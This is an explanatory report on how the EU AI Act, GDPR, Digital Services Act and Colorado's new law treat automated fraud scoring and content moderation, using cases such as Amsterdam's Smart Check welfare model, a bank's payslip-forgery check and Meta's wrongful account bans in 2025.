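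More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, so the model scored ordinary applicants too high and flagged too many of them at the 0.56 threshold. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold.

The bias is more puzzling, because it had reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Applicants with children also did worse. Some of this may have been chance. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and equal numbers of men and women applied, a 22% gap would mean that the model wrongly flagged about 110 women and 90 men. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in six, so a pilot of this size could not show whether the model discriminated by gender.

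In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months of testing. Çapkurt objects that nobody can ever rule out bias with certainty, so the question is how much is acceptable. That seems right, but the model had not clearly outperformed the caseworkers, so the city had little benefit to weigh against the risk. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

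### Would the high-risk duties have stopped it?

The bias tests gave Amsterdam the evidence it needed to stop the project, which the city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and Deloitte had all approved. High-risk classification would help by making providers look for bias even if they were less careful than Amsterdam.

Smart Check would probably have passed a conformity assessment in early 2023, because the reweighted model looked fair on the city's chosen measure. The reversed bias appeared only in use. The AI Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release, and for a system like this one, monitoring may matter more than the assessment beforehand.

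The Act sets no level of bias at which a provider has to withdraw a system. A provider that found a 22% gap would have to take appropriate measures but could adjust the model and carry on, which is roughly what Amsterdam's project team wanted to do. Groot Wassink, who had to defend the project before the city council, decided not to. The Act also gives providers a lot of choice about which groups to compare, so another city could overlook parents as Amsterdam did.

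### The recipients' objection

In March 2022, the Participation Council had already asked the city to end the experiment, which officials had first presented to its members in autumn 2021. The council argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights, and that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, about 47 applications in the pilot would have been fraudulent. Even if the model had flagged all of them, nearly nine in ten of its flags would have been on people who had not committed fraud. The city could answer that the model also looked for honest mistakes, and that catching these early keeps people out of debt.

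The city changed the model's inputs on the council's advice but went ahead with the project. De Koning thought the council would never have accepted it because its members had "too much emotion" about the benefits system. But their objection would have applied whatever the model's error rates, since even an unbiased model would have used every applicant's personal data to look for grounds for suspicion. De Zwart also opposed the model's purpose, and asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

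Officials answered part of this well by pointing out that caseworkers are biased too and that their bias is harder to audit. Reporters could test Smart Check with an invented applicant, as they had tested Rotterdam's model, but a caseworker's judgement is hard to test this way. When DUO checked student grants, staff who chose cases by hand picked students with a non-European migration background for home visits six times as often as others, according to a finding cited by Weerts. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that abandoning it was also a decision to return to a biased process. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

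Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing council member, agreed that the existing process discriminated and said the council had always argued this. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, constant demands for documents and officials' distrust of recipients. Choosing more accurately whom to investigate would not have helped with any of these problems.

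The high-risk duties would not have resolved this disagreement, because the fundamental rights assessment doesn't require the agreement of the people the system will score. Better safeguards might not have won their agreement either. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study of benefit recipients in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it.

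## Fraud checks by banks and insurers

A welfare fraud score is probably high-risk under the EU AI Act, but a bank's fraud check is not, because legislators exempted systems that look for financial fraud from the credit scoring entry in point 5(b) of Annex III.

### What the exemption covers

According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system qualifies for the fraud detection exception to point 5(b) only if fraud detection is its main intended use. The typical example is a tool that spots forged or altered documents, such as identity cards, bank statements and income statements. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a law firm's commentary, calls this a narrow reading. The draft guidelines still leave a fraud detection system outside point 5(b) even if a lender uses its output to assess creditworthiness.

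The exception for fraud detection does not cover other secondary uses. If a bank uses one model both to score borrowers and to calculate its own capital requirements, the Commission says the model is high-risk regardless of its main purpose.

The line between fraud detection and credit assessment is also unclear, because the Commission defines creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay. Some fraudsters borrow in their own names and never intend to repay. A model that looks for them predicts willingness to pay, so it should count as a credit assessment under that definition. A vendor that sells it as fraud detection could still plausibly argue otherwise, and the vendor is the first to judge how the model should be classified.

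The exemption doesn't cover systems that look for money laundering or terrorist financing, which the Commission says are unrelated to financial fraud and subject to other EU law. These systems usually fall outside point 5(b) anyway, because they don't assess creditworthiness. If a bank links such a system to its credit scoring and intends it for both purposes, the system may become high-risk.

### Two refused mortgages

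Suppose Anna and Ben apply to the same bank for a mortgage. A model estimates how likely Anna is to repay, and the bank refuses her because her score is too low. Ben earns enough, but another program classifies his payslip as forged, and the bank refuses him without scoring him. The payslip is genuine, but his employer's bookkeeper had corrected a figure in the file before sending it.

Only Anna's refusal comes from a high-risk system. Once the duties apply, the provider of the credit model must examine its data for bias and declare how accurate the model is. The bank must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, tell Anna that it uses such a system, and explain the system's role in the refusal if she asks. The AI Act gives Ben none of these protections. The provider of the payslip program need not register it or find out how often it mistakes genuine payslips for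 forgeries, because the program isn't on the Act's high-risk list. EU mortgage law does require the bank to tell both of them promptly that it has refused them and whether it relied on automated processing.

Ben is arguably worse off than Anna, because the bank thinks he committed a crime, while it thinks only that she might not be able to repay a loan. Suppose 50 of 10,000 applicants send forged payslips, and the program catches 40 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the honest applicants, or about 100 people. More than two-thirds of the people it flags would then be honest, like Ben. Calling each applicant's employer would clear most of them, but the AI Act doesn't require the bank to do so.

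The passage on fraud is in some tension with the Commission's rule against splitting one system into exempt pieces, because lending software that checks a payslip and then calculates a score looks like one system. But the passage is more specific than the rule and reflects an exemption in the Act itself, so it would probably prevail.

Oddly, nobody has to consider the quality of the forgery result, because it ended Ben's application outright. If the bank had fed it into his credit score, the provider of the credit model would have had to consider its quality.

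### How the models work

A program like the one that stopped Ben checks an application for signs of forgery or a false identity. It may compare a payslip's fonts and layout with those of genuine payslips, look for traces of editing in the file, and test whether the deductions add up. Lenders also compare phone numbers, addresses and devices across applications, because twenty applicants sharing one phone suggests organised fraud.

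Transaction models score payments as customers make them, usually in a fraction of a second. They compare the amount, recipient, device, place and time with the customer's habits and with past frauds. A transfer of someone's whole balance to a new recipient from an unfamiliar phone would score high. The bank lets low-scoring payments through, asks the customer for extra confirmation of those in the middle range, and blocks high-scoring ones or holds them for staff to review.

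The bank trains these models largely on payments that customers later reported as fraudulent. But when it blocks a payment, it learns whether the payment was genuine only if the customer objects. If the customer gives up and pays another way, the bank may record a genuine payment as a fraud it prevented, and a model trained on those records would repeat the mistake.

Fraud is so rare among payments that most alerts are false even when a model's error rate is very low. Suppose 200 of a million payments are fraudulent, and the model catches 70% of the frauds and wrongly flags one honest payment in a thousand. It flags 140 frauds and about 1,000 honest payments, for a precision of 12%. That is slightly lower than the 14% in the earlier example of 100,000 welfare claimants, although the error rate on honest cases is a hundred times smaller. A customer who makes 600 payments a year would have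 about a 45% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors fell at random, but they probably fall more often on people with irregular habits, such as frequent travellers.

Banks rarely publish real figures on their fraud checks. Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017), in *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, cite an estimate that only one in five payments declared fraudulent is fraudulent, and that about one customer in six had a valid payment declined in the previous year. Their method reduced false positives by 54% on 1.85 million payments from a large bank, so there was a lot of room for improvement at the time.

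Fraud losses are better documented. UK Finance, the British banking trade body, reported that criminals stole £1.17 billion in 2024 and that banks stopped them from taking another £1.45 billion. The second figure depends on the banks being right about which payments were fraudulent. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank put payment fraud in the European Economic Area at about €4.2 billion that year.

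### What follows a false alarm

Most blocked payments cause little harm, because the customer confirms them in an app or by phone and they go through. But since October 2024 British banks have been able to hold a suspicious outgoing payment for up to four business days, which could be expensive for someone completing a house purchase.

Losing an account is more serious, because people use it to receive wages and pay rent. Britain now requires banks to give 90 days' notice and reasons before closing accounts opened since 28 April 2026, with exceptions where the bank suspects serious crime. A customer whom a model wrongly links to fraud may therefore lose this protection.

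Banks also warn each other about suspected fraud. In Britain, members of Cifas, a non-profit fraud prevention service, record suspected cases in a shared database, where an entry can stay for up to six years. They filed more than 421,000 cases in 2024. Cifas requires evidence strong enough to justify a report to the police, so a model's score alone should not be enough. Dutch financial institutions keep a similar register, where entries can stay for up to eight years.

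If Ben's bank filed a fraud marker, other lenders could refuse him without seeing the payslip. A lender that only looks up his name in a database is not using AI for that step, so the AI Act would not cover that refusal even if it had no fraud exemption.

Banks' incentives also do little to protect honest applicants. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most scam victims, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. This gives them good reason to stop fraud and close accounts that criminals use. A bank that refuses an honest applicant loses only that customer's business, even though the applicant may lose a house.

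### The case for the exemption

The strongest reason for leaving fraud detection out of the high-risk tier is that banks have to retrain their models often, because criminals change their methods as soon as banks start catching them. A provider that substantially modifies a high-risk system has to assess its conformity again, unless it planned for the change in the original assessment. A bank that waited for reassessment while a new scam spread would fail to protect its customers.

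SIFMA, an American financial trade association, argues in its *Comments on the Proposed Automated Decision-Making Technology and Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026) that disclosing risk scores together with the inputs and inferences behind them could teach bad actors to get around the models.

EU payment law already requires banks to monitor transactions for fraud. It lets a provider skip the usual extra authentication on low-risk online card payments of up to €100 if its fraud rate is no higher than 0.13%, and on those of up to €500 if the rate is no higher than 0.01%. Banks also have their own reasons to limit false alarms, because they lose fees and annoy customers when they block legitimate payments. They can undo most blocks within minutes.

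These are good arguments about payments, but point 5(b) would not cover payment monitoring even without the exemption. A model that checks whether a thief is using someone's card does not assess whether the cardholder can repay a loan. Point 5(b) would not cover most account closures either, for the same reason. The Commission counts bank accounts and payment services among the essential private services, but point 5(b) covers only credit assessments for them.

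So the exemption mainly affects checks on applications for credit, where the arguments for it are weaker. Banks don't reverse a mortgage refusal in minutes, and payment law does not require them to use a program that checks payslips. Forgers do adapt, but they would learn very little from tests of how often the program rejects genuine payslips, particularly as the provider would show the results to a regulator and not to applicants. A duty to run these tests would also help banks, which lose good borrowers when the program makes this mistake.

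Recital 58, which explains the exemption, supports a narrower version. It describes fraud detection systems "provided for by Union law", which fits payment monitoring much better than an optional payslip check. The Commission's draft omits that limit when it summarises the recital, stating that fraud detection systems should not be high-risk in general. But point 5(b) has no such limit either, and a recital cannot add one, so narrowing the exemption would probably need an amendment.

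### Insurance claims

Point 5(c) of Annex III covers AI systems for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The Commission's draft includes private long-term care insurance, personal pensions, and life insurance that pays off a loan. It leaves out car and home insurance, so a program that looks for staged car crashes is not on the list.

The law firm William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* points out that this entry, unlike point 5(b), has no fraud exemption. If an insurer's pricing model also looks for applicants who lie about smoking, the whole model is high-risk. The fraud check avoids this classification only if it is a separate system.

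The Commission says that checking whether a claim is valid, or how much to pay, is distinct from assessing risk, even though the outcome might affect how far someone benefits from their health insurance. Suppose a high-risk system assessed Clara when she applied for private health insurance. Ten years later, another program flags her €20,000 bill for an operation as suspicious, and the insurer refuses to pay. This second program is not classified as high-risk.

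The Commission would classify a similar program as high-risk if a public authority used it to flag applications for sickness benefits. Clara's case is different because a private insurer owes her the money, though she may need it just as much.

There are two reasons to leave insurance claims handling off the high-risk list. Much of the software pays simple claims faster or catches duplicate invoices, and a policyholder can sue the insurer under the contract. The second reason is weaker, because people claiming public benefits can also appeal, and welfare systems are still on the list.

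The draft is less clear about what happens if the insurer also cancels Clara's policy. Its definition of risk assessment includes decisions to revoke cover or change its terms. An insurer that used claims flags to decide which policies to cancel would seem to be assessing risk, whatever use the vendor described. The insurer could then take on the provider's duties.

### The SCHUFA ruling and data protection law

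The GDPR is the main protection in the EU for people assessed by systems outside the AI Act's list. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person express their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

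In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A bank had refused someone a loan, and SCHUFA, citing trade secrecy, would not explain in detail how it had calculated their score. The referring court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The ruling rejected credit bureaus' earlier argument that they only calculated scores and banks made the decisions.

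The court reasoned partly that people would otherwise have a gap in their legal protection. The bank could not explain the score because it did not know how the bureau had calculated it, and the bureau could say that Article 22 did not apply to it.

The ruling was about credit scores, but its reasoning fits fraud scores well. If the bank bought its forgery verdict on Ben from a vendor and refused nearly everyone the vendor flagged, the vendor would probably be making automated decisions under the GDPR, even though its program is exempt under the AI Act. The reasoning also weakens the common claim that a flag is only a preparatory step. Before the ruling, the Dutch data protection regulator declined to apply Article 22 to the childcare benefit model because officials reviewed its selections. That position might still be right where officials actually investigate, but it is harder to defend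 if they nearly always follow the score.

In February 2025 the same court added a right to a useful explanation, in a case about an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after a credit check. The company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. If it claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. This seems a sensible way to handle fraud models too, since a judge can inspect the indicators without publishing them.

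Article 22 of the GDPR is an incomplete backstop. Its recital lists fraud and tax-evasion monitoring among the purposes for which a law may authorise automated decisions, provided the law includes safeguards. A bank can also avoid the article by having an employee seriously consider each case, though this at least gives the applicant a human review. Above all, somebody has to complain. The GDPR requires an impact assessment for this kind of profiling, but it has no equivalent of the AI Act's duty to measure and declare accuracy, so a lender could wrongly reject 100 honest applicants without any of them learning about the others.

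### Colorado's exclusion

Colorado was the first American state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI, and its treatment of fraud detection has changed considerably. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined a system as high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", such as refusing a loan. It excluded anti-fraud technology without facial recognition, unless that technology made or was a substantial factor in such a decision. The exclusion therefore had almost no effect, because a system that didn't influence these decisions was not high-risk anyway. The law would have covered the program that stopped Ben.

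That law never took effect, because Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original was due to start. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains that the new version drops the risk management programmes, the impact assessments and the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. The remaining duties are mostly about disclosure. From 1 January 2027, organisations must give notice that they use automated technology in consequential decisions. If a decision goes against someone, the organisation must explain the technology's role within 30 days, tell the person how to correct wrong data, and offer human review where commercially reasonable.

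The new law also changes the fraud exclusion. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) excludes "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention" from consequential decisions, and its examples include identity verification and legally required monitoring. This exclusion no longer has a condition about influencing a decision, though several others in the same list, such as the one for narrow procedural tasks, still do. The framework of the Colorado AI Policy Work Group (2026) already contained much the same exclusion, so the wording does not appear to be a last-minute addition.

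A bank would read this as covering its refusal of Ben's mortgage. Ben could reply that the payslip check is an activity relating to fraud prevention, but the refusal is a lending decision. He has some support for this. Under another provision, nobody has to disclose information that would compromise legally required fraud prevention programmes, and that exemption would hardly be necessary if fraud checks never played a part in a covered decision.

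Even the industry seems unsure that the exclusion is complete. SIFMA objected that one definition in the state's draft rules would cover many fraud detection functions whenever a reviewer's decision matched the system's output. It also asked the state to confirm that selecting accounts or applications for human review does not materially influence the decision.

The two laws divide financial decisions quite differently:

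| Decision | EU AI Act, under the draft guidelines | Colorado from January 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mortgage refused on a credit score | High-risk | Covered |
| Mortgage refused over a suspected forged payslip | Exempt | Probably excluded |
| Bank account closed for suspected fraud | Not listed | Probably excluded |
| Health insurance claim refused as outside the policy | Not listed | Covered |
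| Health insurance claim refused as fraudulent | Not listed | Probably excluded |

Colorado's law lists claims adjudication as part of insurance, so Clara would be better protected there if the insurer's system decided that her policy did not cover the operation. She would probably lose that protection if the system classified her claim as fraudulent.

Some details depend on rules that the state attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027. The August draft, Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), counts checking accounts as a financial service and gives "Bank ABC closed your checking account" as a model sentence for a notice. It would also require organisations to tell people their risk scores. A closure for a reason other than fraud would clearly require a notice, but the model sentence gives no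 reason for the closure, so it does not show whether a suspected fraudster would receive one.

The rules were still changing in late October. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, said that people could use a disclosed score to reverse-engineer a fraud model. He proposed disclosing the categories of data behind the score instead, and asked for a twelve-month delay after the final rules. The department has promised only to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt.

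Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's law. EPIC, an American privacy group, criticises this and the law's exemptions for many of the industries most likely to use such systems. Ben cannot sue under the law, whether or not its exclusion covers him. If it does, he also has no right under the law to a notice or a human review.

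## Content moderation and account bans

Annex III of the EU AI Act explicitly exempts banks' fraud checks, but it has no entry for content moderation, in which online platforms find and remove posts and accounts that break the law or their own rules. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) counted 630 million moderation decisions that the eight largest social media platforms reported to an EU database for the second half of 2025. These platforms come under a different risk tier scheme, the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law that sorts online services mainly by size.

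### How platforms find and punish violations

The simplest check compares the images users upload with databases of confirmed illegal images kept by child protection organisations. A program computes a short code, called a hash, from each image and compares the codes. The usual kinds of hash barely change when someone resizes or crops a picture, so small edits don't defeat the check. A match is strong evidence that the image is illegal. If the program only compares codes under fixed rules, it may not be an AI system in law, for the same reason that Robodebt probably was not.

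Matching cannot find new material, so platforms also use classifiers, which are models trained on posts that reviewers have labelled. A classifier scores each post for how likely it is to break a rule. The platform might automatically remove posts that score above 0.95, send those between 0.7 and 0.95 to a human reviewer, and leave the rest alone. Lowering the upper threshold to 0.9 would remove more harmful posts before anyone saw them, but also more innocent ones.

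A removal usually also adds a strike to the user's account. Several strikes lead to temporary limits and eventually a ban, but a single finding that a user broke one of the most serious rules, such as those on child sexual exploitation, can be enough for a ban. To find spammers and fake profiles, platforms also run models that assess whole accounts, for example by how quickly they message strangers.

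Some findings go to the police. American law requires platforms to report apparent child abuse images to a national clearing house, which passes the reports on. The DSA requires every hosting service that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety to inform the authorities. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Google had closed the account of a San Francisco father who had photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account.

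### Accounts closed over false accusations in 2025

In 2025 tens of thousands of people complained that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had closed their accounts by mistake, often after accusing them of child sexual exploitation. More than 500 of them contacted the BBC, according to BBC News' *Angry, confused and worried about police*.

One was Ryan, a former teacher in London whose real name the BBC withheld. Instagram banned him in May, saying he had broken its rules on child sexual exploitation, and he spent a month appealing. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and agreed with the ban. At the end of July Instagram restored the account and told him that he had done nothing wrong. Hours after the BBC asked Meta's press office about him, Meta banned him from both Instagram and Facebook. He got Facebook back two days later but was still blocked from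 Instagram when the BBC published his story. He worried that the police would come to his home.

Human review did not help Ryan. It might fail because a reviewer who wrongly restores an abuser's account makes a far more visible mistake than one who wrongly rejects an appeal. Meta has not explained how its reviewer reached the wrong answer.

Lucia, a 21-year-old in Texas who wants to work in juvenile justice, lost her account for just over two weeks under the same rule. Meta did not tell her which post had broken it. She wondered whether a photo of herself and a friend, also 21, in bikini tops had triggered the software. If so, the error is understandable, because a classifier for sexualised images of children has to estimate age, and many adults look younger than they are. Meta restored her account about seven hours after the BBC raised her case.

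Other people lost income or support. Yassmine Boussihmed, who runs a dress shop in Eindhoven, lost clients after her Instagram profile, which had more than 5,000 followers, was taken down in April. Meta restored it in August, after the BBC sent questions. Duncan Edmonstone, who has stage four lung cancer, was cut off from his patient support groups for 12 days over a supposed breach of cybersecurity rules. Meta closed the business account of Talon Doak, a Calgary DJ, citing child exploitation. He had waited about 130 days for an answer to his appeal when CTV News interviewed him for *Albertans among users frustrated over suspended Instagram accounts*.

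There is no reliable count of the wrongful bans. Meta admitted to wrongly closing some Facebook Groups but denied a wider problem. Banned users who go to the press are not a random sample, and some may have broken the rules. In July 2025 Meta said it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and images relating to children. If 1% of those removals were mistakes, Meta wrongly closed about 6,350 accounts over a very serious accusation.

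The complaints continued into 2026. Bell (2026) reported in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* that in June the board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, raised "due process concerns" about account bans. In July, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that people could often appeal only to more AI. Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile on 24 September. Meta closed her appeal within minutes, barred her from appealing again, and left her with chatbots that could not help, according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on reports by The Canadian Press and CBC.

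### Why the AI Act's list leaves moderation out

A classifier trained on labelled posts is clearly an AI system, so lawyers would next consider whether its use is prohibited. A record of strikes looks a little like social scoring, since it tracks someone's behaviour over time and leads to a penalty. But the platform uses conduct on its own service to decide access to that service, so the prohibition on social scoring could apply only if the penalty were unjustified or disproportionate. Ryan's penalty was certainly unjustified, but one mistake would hardly make the whole system illegal.

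The law enforcement entries in Annex III cover systems that police forces use or that others use on their behalf. A platform that moderates for its own purposes and then reports a user doesn't fit that description. The employment entry comes closer because it includes systems that help to end work-related contracts, and a recital extends it to people who work through platforms. A delivery rider whose app closes their account after a fraud flag may well be covered. Boussihmed is not, because she sold dresses to people she reached through Instagram and did not work for Instagram. A video creator who receives a share of a platform's advertising income falls between these two cases.

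Legislators considered adding the recommender systems of major social media platforms, which choose the posts each user sees, to the high-risk category. The European Parliament voted to do so in June 2023, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. A few weeks earlier, Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater* (2023) had noted that several of these platforms had just received the top designation under the DSA.

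The member states did not take up the idea. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating table from that September, includes the Parliament's wording but leaves the columns for the Council's position and the draft agreement blank. Negotiators reached a deal in December, and the final list has no such entry. After the deal, the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* named recommender systems and spam filters as minimal-risk systems that would get a "free-pass".

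Even the Parliament's version would not have helped Ryan, since it covered systems that recommend posts, not ones that remove them. No one seems to have seriously tried to list moderation itself. If legislators did list it now, a supervisor would already be in place. According to Mondaq's *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act*, the 2026 changes put the EU's AI Office in sole charge of certain AI systems built into very large platforms.

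### How the Digital Services Act sorts services

The DSA sorts online services into four levels, each with the duties of the levels below it. The lowest covers all intermediaries, including internet access providers. The second covers hosting services, which store what users upload, and the third covers online platforms, which also spread it to the public. The top level covers very large platforms and search engines, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population.

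Four of the duties matter most to someone whose account a platform has wrongly closed:

| Duty | Who must comply | What the user gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give reasons for each restriction | All hosting services | The rule and facts behind the ban, and whether software made the decision |
| Handle complaints internally | Online platforms, except small firms | A free review that software alone may not decide |
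| Take part in outside dispute settlement | Online platforms, except small firms | An independent opinion that the platform may reject |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Very large platforms and search engines | No individual remedy, but possibly fewer mistakes later |

A service's size is a reasonable proxy for some harms. A rule that wrongly removes political posts does more damage to an election on a service with 100 million users than on a hobby forum. Basing duties on size also keeps small firms from having to build a complaints department. But size is a poor guide to how much one person can lose. Every hosting service must report suspected crimes against life or safety, so a forum with 30 employees could report an innocent member to the police without having to offer them a complaint procedure.

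### Ryan's ban under the DSA

The DSA did not protect Ryan, because he lives in London. If he had lived in Dublin, Instagram would have had to tell him which facts it had relied on, not only that his account broke the rules on child exploitation. Boussihmed does live in the EU, and the BBC found that Meta had not told her or any of the others which post was at fault. Her ban was for "account integrity", which may not depend on any single post, but she was still entitled to the facts behind it.

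Ryan would then have had at least six months to complain to Instagram, and qualified staff would have had to supervise the decision. In the real case, a human checked the ban and got it wrong, so this right might not have changed the outcome.

Ryan's next step would have been an outside dispute body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) is the largest source of evidence on how these bodies work. The Centre, which Irish regulators certified under the DSA, is free for users. It excludes disputes about child sexual abuse material, so it would probably have turned him away.

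Between June 2025 and March 2026, users sent Appeals Centre Europe more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts, of which more than 5,000 were within its remit. It could examine the relevant content in fewer than 150 of those cases, because platforms did not send the content for the others. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the material, and sometimes sent only the short text from the user's profile.

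When a platform sends Appeals Centre Europe nothing, the centre rules for the user by default. That ruling doesn't bind the platform and gives it no reason to think its decision was wrong. The centre takes an average of 65 days to decide a case, across all types of case, which is a long time for a shop that finds its customers on Instagram. The process can work well when a platform cooperates. In one case, TikTok had banned a Romanian user for hate speech and sent the centre the post in question. The reviewers found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok accepted their decision.

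A user can also go to court. In October 2023 X's software wrongly connected a post by the Dutch researcher Danny Mekić with child exploitation, and X restricted his account. He had shared criticism of a proposed EU law against child abuse material. The Amsterdam District Court ruled in July 2024 that X had failed to give him proper reasons and had breached the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. Few people would sue over a social media account, but those who do have a better chance in Europe than in the United States. The US Ninth Circuit appeals court has held that Section 230, which shields platforms from many lawsuits, protected Meta when it closed a Canadian news site's Facebook account, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban*.

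### Automation, errors and appeals

Since September 2023 the European Commission has published platforms' reasons for their moderation decisions in an anonymous database, according to its *DSA brings transparency*. The database's totals are a poor measure of moderation on social media. Maynard warns in *DSA Transparency Database* that a few marketplaces dominate the totals, and that Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings in a month.

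The eight social media platforms describe their use of automation so differently that an overall share would mean little. Software alone made 91% of TikTok's reported decisions, about 154 million in six months. Pinterest marked 99% of its decisions as partly automated. X reported almost no automated decisions but also reported acting on posts the day they were created, a combination Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. Facebook and Instagram marked no decisions as fully automated, but in their separate transparency reports they described extensive automated moderation.

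Platforms must also report the accuracy, precision and recall of their software. Recall is the share of rule-breaking content that the software catches. Facebook reported accuracy of 100%, precision of 96% and recall of 52%. Accuracy can round to 100% even when the software misses nearly half of the violations, because nearly all posts are harmless.

The DSA has stricter rules on reporting accuracy than the AI Act. The AI Act lets the provider of a high-risk system choose which measure of accuracy to declare, while the DSA's reporting template requires all three for every official EU language. Compliance is uneven. Facebook and Instagram reported on all 24 languages and X on seven, while TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country.

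Facebook, with 96% precision, reported 172 million actions that it took on its own initiative under its own rules in those six months. Instagram, with 97% precision, reported 56 million. If those rates applied to all of these actions, about 8.5 million of them were wrong. That is a rough guess, because the platforms measure their own precision and software did not make every decision.

The average may also hide a much lower success rate on the most serious accusations, such as child exploitation. More than three-quarters of Meta's entries in the database concern accounts, and many of these were presumably fake accounts, which are relatively easy to recognise. The template breaks the figures down by language but not by rule, so a user like Ryan cannot find out how often accusations of child exploitation are wrong.

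The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users have challenged 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since the Act began to apply, and that platforms reversed 30% of them. This is not an error rate for moderation as a whole. People who know they broke a rule seldom complain, which raises the figure, but it may also be lowered because some innocent people give up and platforms may wrongly reject complaints, as Meta did with Ryan.

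Outside reviewers disagreed with platforms more often. When Appeals Centre Europe could see the disputed material, it overturned 52% of content removals but only 35% of account suspensions. The suspension figure comes from the few cases in which platforms were able and willing to send the evidence, and those may well be the cases in which the evidence was good.

### Should moderation be treated like a fraud check?

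Most moderation systems assess posts rather than the people who write them. If an overcautious nudity filter removes a user's photo, the harm is small and the platform can undo it in seconds. Many users can also post the photo elsewhere, whereas a benefits claimant has only one welfare office. Treating every spam filter as high-risk would create a lot of paperwork for little protection.

Slow moderation also harms people. Appeals Centre Europe examined more than 2,100 disputes about posts that platforms had left up, and decided in 63% of them that the posts broke the platforms' rules. After a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026, people posted many Instagram comments comparing Black players to monkeys. By the time of its report, the centre had reviewed 20 of these cases and disagreed with Meta in all of them, and several of the comments were still online. If legislators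 made platforms more wary of wrongful removals, more comments like these might stay up. This concern is stronger for images of child abuse, because more people can copy them each hour they stay online.

This argument is weaker against the high-risk duties than it seems. The duties do not require anyone to approve each removal, and a provider that tested its classifier properly would learn about the abuse the classifier misses as well as the innocent people it flags. The banks' objection about frequent retraining is more serious, because abusers change their methods as quickly as fraudsters do.

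Unlike removing a post, banning an account is a judgment on the person, and it can take away years of work. Dawson (2026) reports in *Artist starts legal case against Meta for deleting her Instagram account* that Emma Shapiro has taken legal action over the loss of her archive, audience and professional visibility. A rival service is little use to her or to Boussihmed, because their followers don't move with them. Someone in Edmonstone's position can't easily rebuild a support group elsewhere either.

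For a banned user, the accusation matters as much as the loss of the account. Welfare fraud scores lead to investigations, which may clear the person. Meta accused Ryan of breaking a company rule, so no authority had to decide whether the accusation was true. This is the usual situation. According to the European Commission, 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms. If Meta had also sent a report to the police, he would have faced an investigation as well as the ban.

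Ordinary post removal therefore seems to belong outside the high-risk tier, but the case for leaving out systems that close accounts over suspected serious crimes is much weaker. These systems resemble the bank's forgery check more than a spam filter. The DSA already gives people whose accounts are closed a statement of reasons, a complaint procedure and an outside reviewer, which is more than the AI Act gives Ben, the mortgage applicant whose genuine payslip the bank's software classified as forged. If platforms had sent the outside reviewer the evidence, many of the people in the 2025 wave would have had a workable remedy.

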